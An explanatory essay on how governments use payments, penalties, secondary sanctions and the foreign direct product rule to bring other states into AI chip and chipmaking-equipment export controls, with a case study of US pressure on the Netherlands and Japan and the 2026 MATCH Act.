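# Getting other states to join AI restrictions: payments, penalties and secondary sanctions compared

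## How payments, penalties and secondary sanctions change a state's choice

The effect of a restriction on artificial intelligence (AI), the specialised chips behind it or the machines that make those chips depends on what other states do. If American firms stop selling a chipmaking machine to China and a Japanese firm sells a similar one, China still gets its machine and only the American seller loses. People in the trade call this backfilling. A country that slows its own AI research while its neighbours carry on faces a worse version of the same problem. Congress wrote into the U.S. Code that export controls work best when many countries apply them, and that controls one country applies alone to goods widely available elsewhere generally work less well.

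A government that wants its restriction to hold therefore has to get other governments to join it. Without using force, it can pay them, punish them, or punish foreign firms that deal with the party it wants to isolate. Governments have decades of experience with these methods, mostly over weapons, oil and trade with the Soviet bloc. Since 2019 they have also tried them over AI chips and chipmaking machines.

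### Two kinds of restriction

Some AI restrictions deny inputs to a rival. The main example is the American controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes them as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime that relies on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. A third country that joins such a regime gives up some sales but keeps its own AI industry, and may even hope to gain on the rival.

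Other restrictions would limit a state's own AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, drafted a treaty of this sort in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its members would restrict research that contributes to the most advanced AI, and would aim export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment mainly at non-members. A state that joined would lose far more than sales. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines how such a treaty might later be relaxed, assumes that signatories expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth, but fear such AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

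No state has yet joined an agreement of that second sort. All practical experience with restricting AI comes from denying inputs, and it applies only partly here, because a government's willingness to give up some exports is weak evidence of whether it would give up the technology itself.

### The tools and their legal footing

The sender is the state that makes the offer or the threat, the target is the state whose policy the sender wants to change, and the restricted party is the state or firm that the restriction is meant to deprive. In the chip cases, the sender is the United States, the target is usually a third country such as the Netherlands or the United Arab Emirates, and the restricted party is Chinese.

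An inducement is a benefit that the sender offers on condition that the target joins, such as money, technology, market access or protection. A penalty is a loss that the sender threatens if the target stays out. *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), by the political scientist David Baldwin, distinguishes rewards from punishments by what the target expected when the sender began applying pressure. Anything better than the target expected is a reward and anything worse is a punishment, so a $100 bonus is no reward to an employee who was counting on $200. A sender can also lower the target's expectations by imposing a loss, then offer to reverse it if the target cooperates. The offer counts as a reward only because of the earlier loss. This happens when a country that has always bought American chips freely loses access and is then offered it back on conditions.

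A penalty can fall on the target state as a whole. In August 2025, President Trump put an extra 25% tariff on India over its purchases of Russian oil (DW, *Why does the US use secondary sanctions, and do they work?*, 2025). More often, the penalty falls on firms.

A primary sanction binds the sender's own people and firms in their dealings with the restricted party. Its reach is limited because a state can ordinarily command only its own nationals and whatever happens on its territory. The legal scholar Charlotte Beaucillon, in *‘Secondary Sanctions’*, classifies the ways around this limit. The European Union prefers to persuade other states to copy its sanctions into their own law. The United States prefers to stretch what counts as an American connection, so that its rules cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies or payments in dollars. It also uses secondary sanctions, which require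 no American connection.

Executive Order 13902 of January 2020 shows how secondary sanctions work. It allows the US Treasury to act against a foreign bank that has knowingly handled a significant transaction for certain sectors of the Iranian economy. The bank might be Turkish, its customers Turkish and Iranian, the payment in euros, and the whole business legal in Turkey. Without fining anyone, the Treasury can forbid American banks to keep a correspondent account for the Turkish bank, which it needs to make dollar payments. Beaucillon calls this a "commercial death sentence" for most businesses. The Treasury may also put the bank itself on its sanctions list, in which case the bank's partners could risk sanctions for dealing with it.

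Ruys and Ryngaert (2020), in *Secondary Sanctions*, argue that measures like this are in principle compatible with the international law of jurisdiction, however much they hurt, because no foreign bank has a right to an account in New York and the order to close it binds Americans in America. They are more critical of fines on foreign firms for transactions between foreigners. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas settled for $8.9 billion after it had hidden the names of sanctioned parties in payments that passed through banks in the United States. Ruys and Ryngaert doubt that passing dollars through New York is enough of a connection to justify punishment on that scale. They use "secondary sanctions" for both kinds of measure, while Beaucillon keeps the term for penalties based on dealings with a sanctioned party rather than on any American link. Beaucillon's narrower usage is more useful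 because the two kinds rest on different legal claims.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some goods made abroad. Under the *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the law can cover a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For example, if a Taiwanese factory uses controlled American equipment to make a powerful AI chip for a buyer in China, the seller needs an American licence even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

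The rule dates from 1959 and for decades covered only goods that were themselves sensitive. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) describes how BIS extended it to a single company, the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, in 2020, to Russia and Belarus in 2022, and to advanced chips and supercomputers for China in October 2022. Voetelink describes the link to the United States as the thinnest imaginable. He still thinks the rule is lawful in principle, because international law lets a state legislate against foreign conduct that threatens its security, but he wants the US government to substantiate that threat better. Ruys and Ryngaert reject the claim that US jurisdiction follows US technology abroad, and they doubt that the security argument would justify sanctions on Iran or Cuba. That argument is surely easier to make for advanced chips than for trade with Cuba,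 but it weakens as the list of covered goods grows.

The secondary sanction withdraws a privilege, while the product rule asserts a right to license somebody else's goods. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign Produced Items*, American sanctions reach foreign firms mainly through the dollar, and the product rule mainly through American equipment, software and technology. Either way, the firm has to choose between the restricted customer and something American that it cannot soon replace. Both tools depend on this chokepoint and weaken as substitutes appear. Neither requires the consent of the firm's own government, which is why the United States has also used the prospect of the product rule to press allies, including the Dutch and the Japanese.

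### When a state joins

The target's choice fits in one line. It joins when

**a + qI + pS > c + r**

where

- *a* is its own benefit from joining, such as a safer world or a weaker rival;
- *I* is the inducement, and *q* the chance that the sender pays it and goes on paying;
- *S* is the penalty for staying out, and *p* the chance that the sender imposes it and keeps it in place;
- *c* is the cost of joining, in lost sales or forgone technology;
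- *r* is the retaliation it expects from others, typically the restricted party.

A state that joins can expect to gain *a + qI* and lose *c + r*. A state that stays out can expect to lose *pS*. Joining is therefore the better choice when *a + qI + pS > c + r*.

As an invented example, in any unit of value, let *a* = 2, *I* = 8, *q* = 0.5, *S* = 12, *p* = 0.6, *c* = 10 and *r* = 3. The left side is 2 + 4 + 7.2 = 13.2 and the right side is 13, so the state joins. If the target becomes slightly more sceptical of the threat and *p* falls to 0.5, the left side drops to 12 and the state stays out, even though the penalty, payment and cost are unchanged. With these numbers, the state joins only if *p* is above about 0.58. To win it back at *p* = 0.5, the sender would have to raise the payment above 10, raise the penalty above 14, or convince the target that its chance of being paid is above 0.625.

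Real governments do not have these numbers, and ministries within one government would estimate them differently. The condition is still useful for seeing which of the numbers a piece of evidence bears on.

The United States and China could each impose large penalties on some of their trading partners. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models the short-run effects of ending trade between each of the 3,160 possible pairs of eighty economies. In the median pair, one side loses more than four times as large a share of its economy as the other. The United States is the stronger side against all seventy-nine partners. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with it, while the United States would lose about 1% or less, so the potential *S* is very large. But *r* can be very large too, because China is the stronger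 side against every partner except the United States, and Vietnam would lose a tenth of its activity in a break with China. A state that trades heavily with both may face two threats of similar size, and its choice then depends on which threat it believes. The model assumes that prices stay fixed and that buyers and sellers find other partners for only part of the lost trade. It estimates what each side could do in the short run, but not what either would be willing to do.

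The variables *p* and *q* represent how strongly a state believes a threat and a promise, respectively. Lena Surzhko Harned of Penn State Behrend told DW that the threat of secondary sanctions loses its power once it stops being credible or others find loopholes. Promises can lose credibility too. In 2018 the United States reinstated its sanctions on Iran, many of which it had lifted under an earlier agreement, so any government to which Washington now offers a benefit spread over ten years has reason to lower *q*.

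Trade data don't capture everything a state loses by joining (*c*), because a government that gives way once may expect the sender to demand more later. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, tested this statistically and found that targets concede less when they anticipate frequent conflict with the sender. Senders that expect frequent conflict are also more willing to use coercion, so they tend to use it where it gains them the least. If so, *c* should be lower for a friendly state than for a hostile one making the same concession.

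Finally, *a* depends on who else has joined. If a state stops selling to the restricted party and others make those sales instead, giving them up achieves nothing and *a* falls towards zero. Early members therefore need more payment or more pressure than late ones.

### Joining and then cheating

A state participates when it formally accepts the restriction by law, treaty or licensing policy, and complies when it keeps to the restriction afterwards. The condition above covers only participation. A state that signed to collect *I* or escape *S* has good reason to reconsider whether to comply once it has done so.

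Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 16 if caught. If it keeps the 10 either way, it cheats unless the chance of detection is above 10/16, or 62.5%. If the gain is 15, that threshold rises to nearly 94%. If the gain is above 16, the state cheats even when detection is certain.

That last case is a serious possibility when the restrictions apply to a state's own AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the benefits of a violation may look very large, and that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating the inspectors. Better detection alone may not be enough, and the sender can raise the penalty only as far as it can credibly carry it out. A third option is to reduce what a state gains by violating the restrictions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled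 Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in verification, responds to the objection that any AI agreement would collapse because states would gain too much by defecting. It argues that verification would reduce that gain by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. This holds only as long as nobody compromises the verification.

Payments and penalties also differ in how much monitoring they require. Baldwin observed that a target under threat alone has no reason to comply if it can avoid detection, whereas a target that expects a reward has some reason to offer proof of compliance. The sender still has to check that proof, because it may be false. But paying in instalments, each due only after an inspection, gives the target a reason to let the inspectors in.

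### The firm's calculation

Secondary sanctions mostly bypass the state's calculation and act on companies. In another invented example, a bank earns $5 million from trade with a restricted party and has dollar business worth $2 billion. If its managers see a 1% risk that the US Treasury will cut the bank off, the expected loss is $20 million, so they drop the trade. They would do the same at any risk above 0.25%. The threat therefore needs little credibility to work, whereas 50% was too low for the state in the earlier example.

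Banks often do more than the sanctions require. Beaucillon describes advisers often telling firms to end all business with a newly sanctioned party, even lawful business, because the limits of the sanctions are uncertain and losing access to American markets would be ruinous. A bank can weigh a fine against its profits. Ruys and Ryngaert think that for many companies the loss of access works better than a fine, especially where their activities have strong ties to American markets.

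A small trading firm that earns the same $5 million but has no dollar accounts or American customers, and doesn't plan to have any, faces an expected loss of zero. It keeps trading, and probably picks up the business that the bank has dropped, at a better margin. The methods DW describes include payment in Chinese yuan or cryptocurrency, barter, and deals through shell companies. A secondary sanction thus moves the restricted trade from firms that are exposed to the sender to firms that aren't. The sender's gain depends on whether the unexposed firms can do the same work. Many small traders can move oil, but very few firms can make an advanced chip, and a chip factory full of American equipment is as exposed as the bank.

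A state's formal position can differ from what its firms do. A government may denounce the sanctions, and even pass a blocking statute that forbids its companies to obey them, while its banks quietly comply. Another government may agree to the restrictions while its traders continue the restricted trade.

### What promises and threats cost the sender

Baldwin's most influential observation is that promises burden the sender when they succeed, while threats burden it when they fail. After a successful promise, the target has done its part and expects to be paid. If the target refuses to comply with a threat, the sender must either carry out the punishment, usually at some expense to itself, or show that it was bluffing.

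Suppose a sender offers ten states 8 each. If all accept, it owes 80. If it instead threatens all ten, it owes nothing when they all give in, but if three refuse it has three punishments to carry out. A bigger promise is more likely to succeed and so more likely to have to be paid, which makes big promises expensive. A bigger threat is also more likely to succeed, but success means the sender doesn't have to act, so big threats look like a small burden. Baldwin concluded that a sender should lean towards promises where it expects refusal and towards threats where most will comply anyway, as governments do with ordinary criminal law. By that reasoning, payments suit a restriction that asks a great deal of reluctant states, and penalties suit the policing of a few stragglers.

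Threats are less efficient than they look, though, because some of their drawbacks appear later or elsewhere. Baldwin himself suggested that threats breed resistance, spoil cooperation on other matters, and leave the target less willing to help next time. He drew these hypotheses largely from psychology and everyday observation, and did not test them on states. Legal scholars have since found the same puzzle in domestic law. In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci grant that punishments seem more efficient, since nobody has to apply a punishment that works, but they set out cases in which rewards do better.

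Payment also has a delayed drawback, because it gives other states a reason to appear reluctant. Baldwin compared it to blackmail, since someone known for buying off opponents gives other people a reason to become opponents. In the worked example, suppose a second state's own benefit from joining is 6 instead of 2, with the same penalty, cost and retaliation. It would join without payment, since 6 + 7.2 is more than 13. But it has seen the first state receive a promise of 8, and the sender cannot see its true *a*. By delaying and talking about its exporters, it can look exactly like the first state. The first deal then commits the sender to paying 8 to every state that can plausibly make the same claim.

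In the game-theoretic model in *Economic Rewards versus Economic Sanctions in International Relations*, targets bluff under both rewards and sanctions. A target may feign reluctance so that the sender offers a larger reward, or feign stubbornness so that the sender decides a threat is not worth making. In this model, sanctions are never worse than rewards for a sender that knows the target's real preferences, but rewards can be better when the sender has to guess, as governments generally do.

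## The Netherlands and Japan: US pressure to restrict chipmaking machines

Making an advanced AI chip takes hundreds of steps, and very few companies supply the machines for the hardest ones. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print the chip's pattern on a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and the best of them, immersion machines, hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC needs to make Nvidia's AI chips.

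The Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes the machines that spread and develop the light-sensitive film. It also competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research in selling machines that etch material away or deposit new layers. Another Japanese company, Nikon, sells the only real alternative to ASML's immersion machines.

A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with an immersion machine, but this costs more and causes more defects. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, does this. American officials have therefore pressed the Dutch to restrict first EUV machines, then newer immersion machines, then older ones and the maintenance of machines already in China, and each request would cost the Netherlands more than the one before.

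### 2019: the EUV licence

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials looked for a legal way to stop the sale but found none, because US law at the time covered such a machine only if controlled American content made up more than 25% of its value, and this one fell short. They turned to persuasion, and in July 2019 gave the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence assessment of the risks during a visit to the White House. The licence had expired a few weeks earlier. The Dutch government did not renew it, and ASML has not shipped an EUV machine to China.

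If Washington offered or threatened anything specific, neither government made it public. Persuasion may have been enough because the Dutch had little to lose. The request affected one machine worth roughly $150 million, which ASML could sell to another buyer, and the Dutch government let a licence lapse rather than announce a ban. China's ambassador warned that trade relations would suffer, but no large retaliation followed. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the Dutch would respond to a larger request.

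### The October 2022 rules and the 2023 understanding

On 7 October 2022 BIS stopped American companies from supplying Chinese factories that make advanced chips, unless they had a licence. It also stopped American citizens and residents from helping those factories. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, an American maker of inspection machines, lost business at once. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but its Dutch engineers could continue, as could Tokyo Electron's Japanese engineers.

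By restricting its own companies first, the United States showed the allies that it would accept losses, but it could no longer offer those restrictions in exchange for matching ones. Its companies were now losing Chinese customers whatever the allies did, and the longer the allies waited, the more of those customers Dutch and Japanese companies could pick up.

The Dutch and Japanese prime ministers, Mark Rutte and Fumio Kishida, each visited President Biden in January 2023, and on 27 January officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington. They published no text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included a payment or a threat. Both governments tightened their export controls later that year, without naming China as the target. From 23 July, Japan controlled exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography.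 Sales to 42 friendly countries and territories could go through a simpler procedure, while sales to China needed individual licences. The Dutch government required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines from 1 September.

The Netherlands and Japan did join the restrictions, but their controls were narrower than the American ones. Both governments listed machines, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security also considered which factory would receive them. ASML could still sell a slightly older immersion machine to a Chinese factory that American companies could not supply at all, and it could maintain the machines the factory already had.

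In October 2023, BIS tried to close part of this gap by itself by claiming control over two older ASML immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. In September 2024, the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch described this as their own security decision, but it was also a way to regain authority over a Dutch product. Congress later proposed the same exchange on a larger scale.

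On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it, because the requirement applied to buyers in every country.

### What China bought before the controls took effect

ASML's annual reports give its sales to China, including maintenance and upgrades, as follows.

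| Year | Sales to China (€ billion) | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 2021 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 2022 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 2023 | 7.3 | 26% |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 36% |

Chinese customers had nearly fifteen months' warning between the American rules of October 2022 and the end of 2023, when ASML's licences to keep shipping the newly restricted machines were due to expire. At the start of 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence covering some of these shipments. Press reports said that the US government had asked for the revocation.

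Two years of sales to China at the 2022 level would have brought ASML €5.8 billion. It actually sold €17.5 billion. The extra €11.7 billion is best read as a rough upper limit on stockpiling. ASML said that it had been unable to fill many Chinese orders in earlier years, and that it caught up when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. Many of the machines also went to factories that China was building anyway to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Even so, when governments discuss a restriction for a year before enforcing it, the restricted party has time to buy what it will need, and the allied company earns more in the meantime. Chinese customers still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025.

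Lithography machines last for many years, but they need repairs, spare parts and software updates. A ban on maintenance therefore affects the machines already in China, unlike a ban on new sales. The United States increasingly pressed for such restrictions.

### The 2024 threat and the December exemption

In July 2024, according to press reports, the Biden administration told allies that it was considering applying the foreign direct product rule to machines made by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron if they kept giving China access to advanced chipmaking technology. It particularly wanted the companies to stop servicing restricted machines in Chinese factories.

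Japan also faced pressure from China. Chinese officials reportedly warned of severe retaliation if Japan restricted sales and servicing further, and Toyota worried that China might cut off minerals needed to make cars. In the condition for joining, *S* and *r* rose together.

BIS's new rule, issued on 2 December 2024, applied the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It exempted more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, that had equivalent controls or that BIS expected to impose them. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt, so equipment from those places could need an American licence.

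The exemption was the main thing the United States offered. It was a reward only in Baldwin's sense, because it gave the allies nothing in December that they had lacked in June but spared them a loss they had expected since July. In return, the United States got some of what it wanted. In September, between the threat and the exemption, the Dutch government took over licensing for the two older immersion models. In January 2025 it announced that more measuring and inspection equipment would need licences from April.

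The United States did not get the Netherlands and Japan to end servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that both countries still let their companies maintain equipment in Chinese factories, including equipment the companies can no longer sell there. US rules bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from doing this work. The order of events may partly explain the difference. BIS granted the exemption partly because it expected further controls, and after that, an ally that did not follow through risked much less. BIS could have withdrawn the exemption, but that would have reopened a dispute it had just settled.

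### From a threat to a statute

The Trump administration repeated the demand in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan recommended encouraging partners and allies to follow American controls and not to backfill. For those that did backfill, it named two tools, the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs (duties on a country's goods because of its dealings with a third party). It also recommended a diplomatic strategy that would use incentives to get key allies to comply, but it provided no funding for this.

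An action plan leaves the timing and the decision to the president. In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced bills that would take away much of that choice. One of them is the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

The Commerce and State Departments have 60 days to list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls will cover. A machine belongs on the list if no "country of concern", such as China, makes a comparable one in sufficient volume. "Comparable" means that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use the Chinese machine as the market leader's, or would prefer it. "Sufficient" means enough to meet 75% of current demand from all the countries of concern. This test is close to a legal definition of a chokepoint, and in principle it keeps the United States from restricting goods that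 China can already replace.

Some equipment goes on the list whatever the agencies think, including every DUV immersion machine and the tools that make the vertical connections in the stacked memory chips that AI processors depend on. The covered factories include those of Huawei, SMIC and the leading Chinese memory makers. They also include those of any Chinese chipmaking equipment company, since these companies could eventually replace ASML and Tokyo Electron.

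From the day of enactment, the two departments must press allied supplier countries to adopt two bans. One would cover selling or servicing the listed machines anywhere in China, except in existing factories owned by companies from outside the countries of concern. The other would cover selling almost any relevant equipment to the covered Chinese factories or servicing it there. The departments brief Congress on their progress within 90 days.

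Within 150 days, the United States must apply the controls to its own equipment. For each ally, the departments must certify by the same date either that it has matched the controls, or that it has not, diplomacy is exhausted, and further delay would materially undermine American national security.

A waiver lets the departments extend the certification deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy Departments agree and the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls. The departments must also tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime, which suggests that the sponsors were aware of the stockpiling in 2023.

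If the departments certify that diplomacy has failed, Commerce must bring the ally's machines under American export controls. These can cover foreign equipment with any American content, and equipment containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost all modern chipmaking machines probably contain such a chip.

Commerce could also restrict components. In San Diego, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for ASML's DUV machines, so the United States could let ASML import them only for machines that will not go to China. Servicing, defined to cover repairs, training, remote diagnosis and software updates, would also need an American licence, which Commerce would refuse.

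The Commerce Department may lift the American controls once the ally has adopted equivalent ones. It must restore them within 60 days of a finding that the ally has since materially weakened its own.

The last clause makes lifting the controls optional for Commerce but restoring them mandatory. A Dutch minister who had pushed unpopular rules through parliament would strongly expect American relief but have no guarantee of it. In the earlier notation, the bill raises *p*, the chance of the penalty, close to 1 but leaves *q* to the discretion of American officials.

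The bill offers allies almost no inducement, *I*. It provides no money, market access or technology to encourage them to align their controls, so they can count only on a chance to avoid the penalty. It only requires the departments to outline and assess possible incentives in their 90-day briefing, although the sponsors wrote that a diplomatic agreement, "including through the use of positive incentives", is the best and most sustainable way to align controls.

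### How the text changed

The House version has gone through several drafts. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that sponsors removed some restrictions after objections from allies and American technology companies, but kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. The later drafts include the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), written for a committee in April, and its *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. On the main points, these two drafts agree with each other and differ from the Senate bill.

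| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House drafts, April and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers US control of allied equipment | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm security | Officials do not certify that all allies have matched |
| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
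| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House drafts are milder than the Senate bill in most respects. They would give an ally 240 days before any extension, while the Senate bill allows that long only with an extension. Their presumption of denial leaves more room for exceptions than the Senate's policy of denial. The House drafters dropped the Senate's sentence supporting positive incentives, though they still wanted a report on any additional incentives needed.

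The House drafts, however, have a stricter trigger. Under the Senate bill, the American controls on an ally's equipment would take effect after officials formally find that diplomacy is exhausted and that delay would do material harm. Officials who did not want a fight with the Netherlands could hesitate to make that finding, even though the bill requires them to certify something by the deadline. Under the House drafts, they would only have to list the allies that had not matched US controls, and the controls on those allies' equipment would follow. The House wording therefore gives an ally less reason to hope that Washington will back down at the last moment, even though it allows three more months.

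The House drafts would also have Commerce write to the chief executives of the allied toolmakers, setting out their legal obligations and the penalties for breaking them. The companies, as well as their governments, would then have to decide whether to comply. ASML could hardly ignore such a letter, because it needs American components for machines it sells worldwide.

Reports from early December 2026 disagree about whether the MATCH Act would pass that year, mainly because some were written before the defence bill appeared and others after. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's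 warning that the act was too broad and might miss the package. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

As of 9 December 2026, the act is part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but it is not law. The House could vote within days, after which the Senate would have to pass the bill and the president sign it. Semafor reported that the chip bills faced opposition from the White House. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one section has to weigh it against the rest of the bill.

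Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version in the defence bill is softer than the original. He said it would still require a ban on using American technology in several critical advanced tools exported to China, which allies can currently sell there. Their report does not give the deadline, the waiver or the expiry date, so the House drafts are only a guide to these terms.

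### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the act. He had already argued that it went too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements (ABC News, 2026, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*). Both objected that Europeans should decide for themselves what they export. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued more narrowly that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another, IO+ also reported.

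If Šefčovič's complaint about the method were the only objection, a negotiated agreement with exactly the same controls would resolve it. The act allows 150 or 240 days to reach one, though it largely fixes the outcome in advance. If the main objection is lost business, a politer negotiation would not help much, and the United States would have to compensate for the loss or ask for less.

Estimates of that loss vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. ABC News reported that the investment research firm Morningstar estimated the loss at €5 billion to €7 billion, which is 15% to 21% of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. Morningstar added that ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere because so many other customers want them. If so, the lasting loss is much smaller than these estimates, at least while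 the AI boom continues. Boero's *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (2026) reports that ASML opposes the act and fears knock-on effects across the chip industry.

Besides lost sales, the Dutch government may be weighing the risk that agreeing to this US request will lead to another. It restricted exports of EUV machines in 2019, newer immersion machines in 2023 and two older models in 2024, and the United States asked for more each time. Drezner's finding that states concede less when they expect frequent conflict may therefore now apply to a close ally.

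China could also retaliate. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its objections in July, when senators moved to put the chip bills into the defence package. China might punish the Netherlands even for controls the Dutch government had opposed, but that government could tell Beijing that Washington had imposed them. This would be harder to say if it had adopted the controls itself, so it has some reason to let the deadline pass and let Washington take the blame.

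The Dutch have few ways to protect ASML once the controls apply. The EU's blocking statute covers only the American laws listed in its annex, and a company that obeyed it would still need American parts. European governments made President Reagan withdraw similar sanctions over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, but that dispute was settled politically, after their companies had defied the American orders.

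### The sponsors' reply

Supporters of the act answer that the present arrangement is unfair and does not work. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese counterparts, and that Chinese companies get around controls on particular factories by buying through front companies. Countrywide controls would remove the advantage of using a front company, because no Chinese-owned factory could legally receive the machines.

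The argument about backfilling is strong for some machines and weak for others. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, so when an American company loses a Chinese order, Tokyo Electron may win it. American maintenance engineers have also had to leave factories where Japanese and Dutch engineers still work. But no American company makes immersion lithography machines, so ASML takes no sale from an American rival when it sells one to China. If ASML stopped selling them there, Nikon would be best placed to fill the orders, and ASML would lose the sales.

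For lithography, the case for the act has to rest on security, meaning what Chinese chipmakers could do with the machines. That case is serious, because SMIC makes its most advanced chips with them. The Netherlands is entitled to its own opinion on it, since it is hardly free-riding on an American sacrifice.

The Dutch have one reason to prefer a joint rule, which is that ASML and Nikon both make immersion machines. If the Netherlands alone restricted them, Nikon could supply the customers ASML lost. The act would set the same deadline for every allied supplier, making joining more worthwhile for each of them (*a*, in the earlier notation). A negotiated agreement between the three governments could do the same without the dispute over jurisdiction.

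### Selling H200 chips to China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was far better than any chip Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there, though it was not the company's best. A year later, the US government still permits such sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

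This makes the demand on the allies harder to justify. Withholding immersion machines is meant to limit how many advanced AI chips China has. If China can buy some of those chips from Nvidia, withholding the machines achieves less, and *a* falls. The sacrifice also looks uneven, because Nvidia makes money from China and the US Treasury takes a share, while the Netherlands is expected to give up its own company's sales and get nothing in return.

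The two policies can be reconciled. A chip provides computing power for a few years, after which the buyer needs a replacement that the United States can refuse to sell. A lithography machine can make chips for much longer. An American government could sensibly sell China some chips to keep it dependent on Nvidia, while denying it the machines to make its own. Chinese buyers who can get H200s might also put less money into Huawei's alternatives.

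But the Dutch can use the same argument. If selling chips keeps China dependent on Nvidia, then selling and maintaining older lithography machines keeps it dependent on ASML and leaves Chinese toolmakers with fewer customers. Washington would have to explain why dependence works for chips but not for machines. It might answer that the machines let China build its own chip industry, whereas imported chips do not. That answer is reasonable, but it rests on judgments of degree and timing, on which allies can disagree in good faith.

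The United States has as much power over ASML as it did before the H200 decision, because the American parts are still indispensable. But Washington is now less able to persuade, so it has to rely more on threats. Congress could repair some of the damage through the same defence bill, which McGuire says would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The United States would then be giving up some of its own sales while asking the Dutch and the Japanese to give up theirs. But the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so a ban covering only Blackwell would still allow H200 sales and leave the Dutch with much the same complaint.

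## The UAE and Pax Silica: access to American chips in return for alignment

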